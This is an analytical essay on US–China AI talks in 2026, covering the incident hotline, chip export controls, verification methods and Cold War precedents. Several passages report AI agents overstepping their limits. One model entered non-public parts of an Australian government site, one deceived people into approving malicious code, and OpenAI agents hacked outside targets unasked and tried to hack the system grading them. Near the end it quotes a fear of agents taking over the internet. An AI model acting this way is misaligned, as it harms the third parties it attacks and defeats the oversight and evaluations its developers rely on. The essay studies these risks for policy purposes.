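Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's own announcement used "AI" instead, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is probably harmless, since both governments seem to mean the same technology. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that would far surpass human abilities, and an official who read the American text that way might conclude that it did not cover a serious accident with an ordinary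 model.

In the month before the agreement, each government treated calls for restraint as a trick. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development of the most powerful models and argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese officials and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" that would help the United States. Both governments had softened their language by the summit, but Trump still said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

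The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said in October that the countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Bessent's aims were narrower. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, in a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list these subjects. A dialogue can continue for a while despite such a difference, as the security conference in Helsinki did, but there each side eventually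 accepted what the other wanted in return for what it wanted itself.

### An alarm without instructions

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and began hacking into Chinese power stations, Beijing might think the United States was attacking. An early American warning could prevent a war. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents each should report, or how to respond to a warning.

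Two recent cases show how much depends on the threshold for reporting incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented false identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. If the models had done these things to Chinese targets, a cautious official would want to report both. A threshold based on damage might exclude both cases, while one based on unauthorised behaviour would include them, along with many smaller cases that could distract from the important ones.

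People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, a teleprinter link popularly imagined as a red telephone. In a June 1963 memorandum, the superpowers specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, added a backup radio circuit, and promised to deliver messages promptly to their heads of government, but they did not specify when the link should be used. They did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. By then, Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had already used the link to good effect during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967.

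The lack of a published threshold doesn't make the AI channel useless, since the US–Soviet hotline worked for eight years without one. The comparison is less encouraging on staffing, because the superpowers staffed their teleprinters day and night from the start. Past crises between the US and China add to the concern. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing, and in 2023 Beijing refused a call about the balloon. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work may do as much to prevent a misunderstanding as the AI channel.

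An AI incident will also usually begin inside a company. Its engineers have to notice the problem, understand it and tell their own government before that government can warn another. They may prefer to wait until they are sure. In the Cold War, the people who would have discovered a missing warhead already worked for the state.

Governments also have reasons to stay silent, because reporting an accident reveals what their models can do and how well they control them. After the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty that required them to report nuclear accidents whose effects might cross a border. That rule is easier to enforce because other countries can detect radiation. But a foreign government might never learn that an AI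 model had escaped, or might see only what looked like an attack by an unknown hacker.

A government could also use the channel to give a false warning, blaming a runaway model for a cyberattack it had ordered, and the other side would have little time to decide whether to believe it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about the opposite mistake, that one side will read a technical accident as an attack. He thinks the countries need shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Those would help with both problems, since a warning that had to include technical details would be harder to fake.

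The channel is worth having even in its present state. Setting it up takes very little, and a government that receives a warning it doubts is probably no worse off than one that receives no warning. The exception would be a government that relied on the channel and took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had an understanding that a person would always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI would not carry out "major military actions" on its own. He called it one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

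If both governments accepted this, it would go well beyond the Lima statement by covering conventional war. But the Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is close to what Wang Yi said in October about AI in general, and it does not mention military action. No other Chinese text seems to provide the missing confirmation. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment.

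Xi may have privately agreed to something that Beijing did not want to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a more specific military promise. In the second case, an American official could accuse China of breaking a promise it never thought it had made.

Bessent's statements are inconsistent. Taken literally, a rule about "any military decisions" would require a person to approve every shot from the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, which the US Navy has operated for decades and will not give up. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That version is more realistic but restricts much less. A commander could comply while launching a thousand drones that choose their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the leaders used in Lima. Udinmwen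 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

It is unclear whether the governments held another exchange in November, as they promised in September. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there. But two days before they met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, and by early December neither seems to have published an account of a working session. If the presidents' conversation was the exchange, the dialogue has so far produced a call for human control and a disputed sentence about military action.

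The leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could include AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reports before the meeting have mostly covered tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and neither government has announced that it will use the summit to publish rules for the incident channel.

### How much the promises are worth

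Anyone who drove to West Berlin after June 1972 could see whether Moscow was keeping the Berlin agreement. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging whether the US and China are following through on the results of their AI talks.

| Result | What it obliges the governments to do | What outsiders can observe | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to talk, November 2023 | Hold talks, with no number or dates | Whether officials meet | Almost none, as 2025 showed |
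| Lima statement, November 2024 | Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a human | Almost nothing, short of a leak | Embarrassment, and perhaps a race to automate |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Hold an exchange by the end of November | Whether officials meet, if they announce it | A minor quarrel |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a line, with no published duty to use it | Whether the line exists, but not whether a government kept silent | Very high if silence after a serious accident led to a crisis |
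| Military understanding, November 2026 | Involve a human in major operations, on Bessent's account | Very little before a war | Low for Beijing, which has not published it |

The incident channel is the best option because a government could harm itself by not using it. If a Chinese model damaged American hospitals and Beijing said nothing, Beijing would risk American retaliation for an attack it had not ordered. Both expansionist and security-seeking governments would want to avoid that, so the channel can work without trust. The 1963 hotline worked for the same reason.

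That also means it cannot show either government what kind of rival it faces. In Kydd's account, a gesture is informative only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by making it. None of the promises in the table meets that standard so far. China could have made all of them while planning to overtake the United States and exploit its lead, and the United States could have made them while planning to keep China behind permanently.

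The exchange on testing that Bessent wants might help each government judge the other's intentions. A laboratory cannot explain how it checks a model for dangerous abilities without revealing something about what the model can do and what the tests might miss, and a government bent on gaining an advantage would be reluctant to allow that. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. That is sensible when the two governments distrust each other this much, but sharing less also means that each side learns less about the other's intentions.

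## Do the controls and the talks help or hinder each other?

In 1967, the ministers called strength and détente complementary without having to prove it. Several episodes since 2024 have tested that claim for AI. The talks on AI have mostly survived the chip controls, but the Trump administration has softened or delayed some of the controls for the sake of its trade talks with Beijing.

### Protest and suspension in 2024

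Before the Geneva meeting of May 2024, American officials told reporters that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation protested against them anyway. Its leader oversaw the foreign ministry's relations with North America, so he was unlikely to discuss AI without mentioning chips. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced that tariffs on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50 per cent.

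The protest does not seem to have done much harm. The governments never held a second round, but Xi agreed to the Lima statement in November even though the United States had not relaxed its main chip rules. Washington tightened those rules sixteen days later. The next day, Beijing retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons, but it did not withdraw from the statement.

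Beijing behaved differently over Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended the nuclear arms control talks that the two governments had begun only the previous November. China's foreign ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had ruined the political atmosphere and that Washington was entirely responsible. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disagreements with the United States.

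Those arms sales resemble NATO's military strength more closely than chip controls do, because the weapons are meant to make an invasion fail. So in the clearest case of one track stopping the other, real deterrence stopped talks about nuclear weapons. Beijing may also have wanted an excuse, because it had never been keen to discuss its nuclear forces.

### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

In April 2025, mainly in response to Trump's tariff increases, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors and missiles. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by a critic of the chip controls, describes China's mineral restrictions as retaliation for those controls. That is true of the gallium ban but largely not of the April licences.

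The two disputes soon merged. In May, a day after the governments announced a tariff truce, the Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law. Beijing said this undermined the truce. In late September the department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by one already on it. Ten days later, China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a rule much like the American ones on foreign-made chips.

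Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called China's rule a "global supply-chain power grab", according to The Standard's *Bessent blast Chinas rare earths curbs urge Beijing not to implement them*. He and Bessent also stressed that Washington did not want to escalate. When Trump and Xi met at the end of October, China suspended the new rule for a year and the United States suspended its extension of the blacklist.

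An American control had provoked a Chinese one strong enough to make Washington retreat, and both of Jervis's models can explain this. In the deterrence model, China threatened American factories, won a concession and learned that threats work. In the spiral model, each government thought it was defending itself against the other's latest rule.

The United States got less from the truce than it had hoped. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute, of American imports of the restricted rare-earth metals and compounds from China. These imports fell by about 75 per cent, from an average of 76.8 tonnes a month before April 2025 to 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026. Some buyers may have found other suppliers, but a fall that large suggests Beijing was still limiting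 sales.

The lack of an AI dialogue that year is weak evidence against the controls, since the tariff dispute could explain it just as well.

### Keeping chips off the agenda

Bessent proposed the AI alert system in September 2026. Stanciuc noted that the trade truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth rule were both due to expire on 10 November. Beijing could therefore make a strong threat. Greer still excluded AI chips and chip-making equipment from the talks, although Beijing had pressed more consistently for changes to the controls on them than for anything else.

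Greer called the chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and the country's way of staying ahead in the race for superintelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). Bessent was more conciliatory. Newsday's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Chinese state media said only that the two sides had discussed AI issues.

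Less than a week later, both governments confirmed that they would set up the incident channel, CBS News reported. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart also extended the trade truce to 10 January. Beijing accepted an AI agreement without getting anything on chips in return, which is fairly good evidence that the two subjects can be kept separate.

The evidence has limits because Beijing gave up almost nothing in the agreement. Washington had also approved H200 sales to China earlier in the year, outside the AI talks, so the Chinese negotiators had already seen it loosen the controls once. They might insist on discussing chips if the Americans asked for inspections of Chinese data centres.

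### The rule before Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told a New York audience that the American objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Six days later, on the day Trump left for Asia, the administration released the rule on remote chip access, which Bessent's department had helped write.

Domestic events explain the timing of this move at least as well as a wish to show strength before a summit. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the company that rented computing power to Chinese firms. Bessent had then publicly accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Megaspeed.

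China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists" but also asked for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). That wording let Beijing complain without cancelling anything.

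The Shenzhen meeting went ahead and was warm. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told him that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

Xi had other reasons to continue. He was hosting a summit of Pacific economies that week, and the trade truce had less than two months left. The meeting shows that Beijing thought good relations mattered more than a protest over one rule. It is weaker evidence about AI, since the leaders' only reported result on the subject was a military understanding that China has not confirmed. Nobody can tell whether Xi would have agreed to more without the rule.

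There was also evidence that week that talks can weaken controls. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account that evening, saying that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

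Trump was defending a cabinet member, so his explanation may be too kind or simply wrong. But it fits the Congressional Research Service's report that the administration held back other controls during tariff talks.

### What Beijing thinks the controls are for

Chinese officials say the controls are part of an effort to stop China's rise. Xi told political advisers in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. In November 2026 the foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese high-tech industries.

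Jake Sullivan answered this charge a month after Xi made it, calling the controls "tailored measures" that covered a narrow slice of technology and denying that they were a technology blockade. But he had also called for as large a lead as possible, and the Commerce Department later openly set out to impair Chinese chip-making. Beijing can fairly conclude that Washington wants to slow China's chip industry. The further conclusion that Washington wants to keep China weak in general is more doubtful.

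China's protests against the controls are weak evidence of its aims, because a government would object whether it sought security and felt threatened or sought expansion and found the controls in its way. American officials repeat Acheson's mistake of 1949 when they treat the protests as proof of bad intentions.

Some Chinese scholars think the rivalry is making AI more dangerous. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that the science was advancing while US–China relations deteriorated, and that this was harming cooperation on the risks. The scholars at Fudan who welcomed the Beijing summit were more optimistic, so not all Chinese academics think the controls rule out useful talks.

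If the controls cause China's push for self-reliance, relaxing them should reduce it. In July 2025, as Washington prepared to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which Chinese officials reportedly found insulting. Regulators summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, and the government discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing later restricted imports of the more powerful H200 too.

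By then, Chinese leaders seem to have seen any dependence on American chips as a weakness, whether Washington was withholding the chips or offering them. Critics of the controls are probably right that they strengthened the case for self-reliance, but lifting them now would be unlikely to reverse that effect.

### Four views of the connection

Bessent thinks American strength makes the talks possible. In May 2026 he said that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He doubted that the Chinese would hold the same discussions if they were well ahead. The Harmel Report similarly claimed that defence was the necessary condition for relaxing tensions.

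However, Bessent credited the American lead rather than the controls, and American companies would probably be ahead for a while without the controls. Beijing also has its own reasons to talk, such as keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which Bessent himself expected the talks to cover. Leverage also normally requires some willingness to trade. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported in June that Bessent saw China getting ahead as the greatest danger, so he is unlikely to give up the lead to improve the talks.

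The Cairo Review essay takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that American policy has blocked an international system for AI safety, because no rules can work worldwide without China's government and companies. It also warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were about to reach human-level AI using chips made there. Its author took part in a closed meeting in Paris where China presented its own network of AI safety organisations, and thought the controls were putting such contact at risk.

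The essay's claim that the controls "blocked" talks was too strong, because the two governments agreed on an incident channel about a year later with the controls still in place. The essay also treats China's leading AI companies as almost wholly civilian, but this matters less than it seems because an intelligence service could use a civilian model to find flaws in foreign software. A weaker and more convincing version of the argument is that a government that believes its rival wants to hold it down may discuss accidents but refuse to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

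Other critics distrust the talks. Semafor reported in May 2026 that some sceptics thought an AI dialogue with China could backfire, and that the debate did not divide strictly along party lines. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, complained in 2023 that Washington was postponing tough measures to get meetings, which he called "zombie engagement". A year later he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, compared Biden's approach to the détente of the 1970s and argued that the United States should try to win the competition instead of managing it.

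The argument about delay has some merit, but its examples come mostly from trade talks, where China had rare earths to offer. Washington is not publicly known to have given up a chip control to get talks on AI safety. It imposed one of its strictest chip controls in the week scheduled for the November dialogue.

Greer and Sullivan would keep the controls and the talks separate. Sullivan wanted intense diplomacy alongside controls that he defended on security grounds, and Greer refused to negotiate about the chips. The Biden administration took the same position before the Geneva talks.

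China has often rejected this kind of separation. In 2021 Wang Yi told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that cooperation on climate could not remain an oasis surrounded by desert. The following year Beijing suspended climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It has been more flexible about AI, perhaps because it too fears an accident. But the American arrangements make separation harder, because Bessent negotiates over both tariffs and AI, and his department helps write the chip rules. The Straits Times noted that his November speech on AI also covered the trade relationship.

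### A floor or a bargaining chip

A government can treat its controls as a floor, keeping them in place however the talks go and changing them only if the security risk changes. Or it can treat them as a bargaining chip that it will give up in return for sufficient concessions. NATO treated its armies as a floor in 1967 and its planned missiles as something closer to a bargaining chip in 1979.

Greer described a floor for chip controls in September 2026, but the administration had already traded away controls on design software and suspended the wider blacklist. The H200 sales are also hard to reconcile with a floor. Several Chinese companies each bought about 10,000 of these chips. That gives each company roughly thirteen times the computing power that the November rule treats as significant when a Chinese company rents it abroad.

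According to a New York Times report relayed by IANS, Greer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and much of the National Security Council staff wanted broader limits on chips, while Lutnick preferred a softer approach. Some supporters of the limits feared that Trump would reverse the new rule or trade it away in Shenzhen. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, thought that Trump's faith in his own deal-making often worked against him. There is no public evidence that Trump offered Xi the rule, but if Beijing believes that he might, it has a reason to hold back cooperation on AI and wait for a better offer.

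If Washington keeps the controls as a minimum regardless of what China does, China gains nothing by showing restraint, and a government seeking security could reasonably see the controls as a permanent attempt to keep it behind.

How trading away the controls would affect the hedge depends on what Washington got in return. If it gave them up for soybean purchases or rare earths, it would lose some protection against an expansionist China without learning anything about whether China was expansionist. This would be less reckless than disbanding an army, because the American armed forces would still deter an attack. But it would weaken the first track without improving the second, and it would encourage Beijing to find more supplies that it could cut off.

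Exchanging some of the controls for verified limits on dangerous AI would be much more defensible, since both sides would give up something that mattered for security. The main danger is that China could break its promise overnight, while the United States could not recall chips it had already delivered. That loss would shrink over a few years as the chips became outdated, but chipmaking machines could help China for much longer.

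A sensible version would therefore use small steps. Washington could license a limited number of chips each quarter once inspectors had visited the agreed data centres, and stop if the visits stopped. It would keep the tools restricted. NATO followed a similar principle in 1968 when it offered force reductions only if the other side made them too.

For this to work, Washington would have to tell China what it must do to get the controls relaxed. Congress may limit what a president can offer. ABC News describes a Senate proposal to let Congress review licences for advanced chips bound for China. That would make it harder for a president to give up the controls in a trade deal, but it could also make it harder to relax them in return for something worthwhile.

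### Do the tracks spoil each other?

In the table of policies, the case for hedging fails if the two tracks interfere so much that pursuing both is worse than strength alone against either kind of rival. Nothing between 2024 and 2026 has come close to that level of interference. The United States has kept most of its controls and still obtained the Lima statement and the incident channel. With controls alone, it would have neither, and China would probably have pursued self-reliance anyway.

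The condition that the controls and the talks not undermine each other seems to hold for now, mainly because the talks have involved such small commitments. Xi can attend a summit three days after a new chip rule and agree that humans should control AI, but he would find it much harder to admit American inspectors to a data centre after such a rule.

The trade talks are the greater danger to the hedge because they have already weakened the controls more than once and because the same officials now handle AI. The truce expires on 10 January 2027. If Washington reverses the November rule to renew the truce, critics who called the talks a trap will have their best example yet.

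## Which differences from the Cold War weaken the comparison?

A policy designed for missiles may not suit AI, even if Washington keeps its chip controls and its talks with China from undermining each other. AI is harder to inspect than missiles and changes faster. Private companies build it, and the talks leave out the allies on whom the controls depend. AI could also harm both countries without either intending it.

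### Checking what the other side is doing

The most successful nuclear agreements limited large objects. Satellites could count missile silos, so SALT I needed no inspectors. The INF Treaty did need them, partly because the banned SS-20 looked much like the SS-25, which Moscow could keep. Inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the two apart, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no equivalent physical test.

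A government can copy or hide a model like any other file, and nobody can tell from outside a building what the models inside can do. Software that helps officers assess a missile warning might run on a few chips in a bunker, so counting hardware would not reveal it. In this respect AI is more like the germ weapons Moscow hid for about twenty years than the missiles it destroyed.

Chips are easier to count than models, so most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think tracking is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory.

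The comparison is weaker because satellites can miss small data centres. They reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because these sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips may have the same chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The American rule of November 2026 treats about 760 H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, as significant, but satellites could miss a site with ten times that many.

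A government that tried to hide a data centre could make it even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

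In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six possible sources of evidence about known data centres. Chips could log their own work, and separate devices could record the data passing between chips or the power they draw. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade the technical methods until researchers make much more progress. The human methods are the most ready, but it is unclear how well they would work.

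Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that most verification methods needed years of research, but that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. The strength track therefore helps the détente track, although this benefit will shrink as China makes more of its own chips.

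The experimental work is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew during different kinds of work, including training runs hidden within the ordinary running of a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world. Monitoring 100,000 chips whose owner wants to cheat would be much harder than testing one chip in a laboratory.

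The best reply is that nuclear verification also started small. Fifteen years passed between SALT I and the on-site inspections of the INF Treaty. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites this precedent. Amodo supplied equipment for the H200 experiment, so it gains from more work of this kind, but the precedent still shows that rivals can test a method together before either depends on it.

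The American and Chinese governments could run a similar experiment at one data centre each. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the AI dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Until those exist, each government should promise only what the other can check or what it has its own reasons to do.

### Two years instead of twenty

NATO pursued its policy for twenty years before the INF Treaty, long enough for a Soviet leader who wanted a deal to come to power. Several forecasters think AI will leave much less time. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Before this update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They rely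 mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to come more slowly. They accept that AI is transformative and may automate AI research, but argue that its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Fist and Khan take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but are less sure how much that automation would speed up AI development.

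Forecasts that moved by years within a few months could move back, but a government still has to plan for the possibility that they are right. A short timetable weakens the hedge because rivals learn about each other through repeated small bargains. At one bargain every three months, they would have 80 chances to learn in twenty years but only eight in two.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how time could also undermine an agreement that both sides are keeping. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their best AI models. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns mostly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so if the follower waits 24 months before cheating, it needs only 5.74 months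 to catch up.

A country with less time to respond needs more monitoring, which costs money. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once catching up takes less than 6.89 months. The agreement reaches that point after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is nearly twice as long as the agreement could last with monitoring at half the cost.

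In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Chip controls in the model therefore allow time to respond to a betrayal, as NATO's armies did. The exact numbers deserve little weight because Gan chose them to illustrate a scenario. The six-month gap is also double Sebastian Raschka's estimate for publicly available models, and a smaller gap would leave less time.

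The policy should therefore have review dates, and each government should decide in advance what it will do if the other cheats. Both should also start testing inspections now, because waiting for a crisis would leave no time to develop the methods if the forecasters are right, while the governments will only have spent a little money early if the sceptics are right.

### Allies outside the room

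In the 1967 Harmel Report, fifteen governments promised each other franker consultation. The AI talks include only the United States and China, but the chip controls also depend on several other governments. The most advanced lithography machines are Dutch, Japanese companies make other essential tools, and two of the three producers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Chinese AI chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of American and allied export controls.

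Japan and the Netherlands have reasons to worry about a US–China deal made without them. Both tightened their export rules in 2023, which cost their companies sales in China. If Washington relaxed its controls in exchange for Chinese soybean purchases, they would find it harder to justify keeping theirs. In 1967, West Germany had a similar fear that its allies would make a deal with Moscow without it.

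Taiwan is the hardest case because any agreement to track new chips would have to begin largely in its factories, and Beijing does not accept that Taiwan has a legitimate government. Chinese officials would need to trust Taiwanese production records or inspectors working on the island. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such political obstacles out of their analysis, but they may stop an agreement before technical obstacles do.

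The superpowers also negotiated SALT and the INF Treaty without their allies. But during the INF talks, American officials regularly briefed the other NATO governments in a Special Consultative Group and heard their objections. Washington could set up a similar group with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to meet before and after each round of talks with China. The United States can already force many foreign companies to follow its chip rules, but this does not give their governments a reason to support the policy.

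The incident channel also needs to include more countries. The two cases in 2026 that raised questions about its threshold involved an Australian government website and a British security test, and a line between the United States and China would not have warned the Australian or British government.

### Companies with their own interests

AI companies own their models, decide when to train and release them, and employ most of the people who understand them. During the Cold War, governments owned the finished missiles and controlled their use, although arms manufacturers also lobbied and Hines thought that Soviet factories often decided what to build. AI executives also attend diplomatic events. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were expected at the state dinner for Xi in September.

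Chip tracking shows how commercial interests can affect both deterrence and détente. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips and make companies report diversions, a sponsor told a House committee, according to a US Congress transcript (2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

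Foster was recalling spoken conversations, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about them. If he was right, the industry was resisting a practical measure that would make smuggling harder and help verify an agreement with China.

Other companies want tighter controls. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva in 2024, later joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also argued publicly that democracies must lead in AI. Both claims may be right, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Officials should ask people with no financial stake in the controls to check what Nvidia and Anthropic tell them about national security.

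The Trump administration has mostly relied on promises from AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

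Voluntary measures can be useful because companies can adopt them before a legislature acts. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which lets them check whether it keeps its safety commitments. They are a little like the INF Treaty inspectors at the factory gates, except that they do not report to a foreign government. But Washington cannot promise Beijing prompt warnings if a company may decide when to report an accident. Washington needs a law that requires companies to report serious incidents immediately.

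Congress has moved faster on exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 3 December congressional leaders had cleared three export-control bills for inclusion in the annual defence act. One would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. During that time, neither Nvidia nor the president could bargain over those chips.

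### A danger that neither side intends

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' systems. In the more serious case, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) notes that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they also tried to hack the system grading their performance. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. That is one executive's guess, and the July attack did little damage, but no hostile government was behind it.

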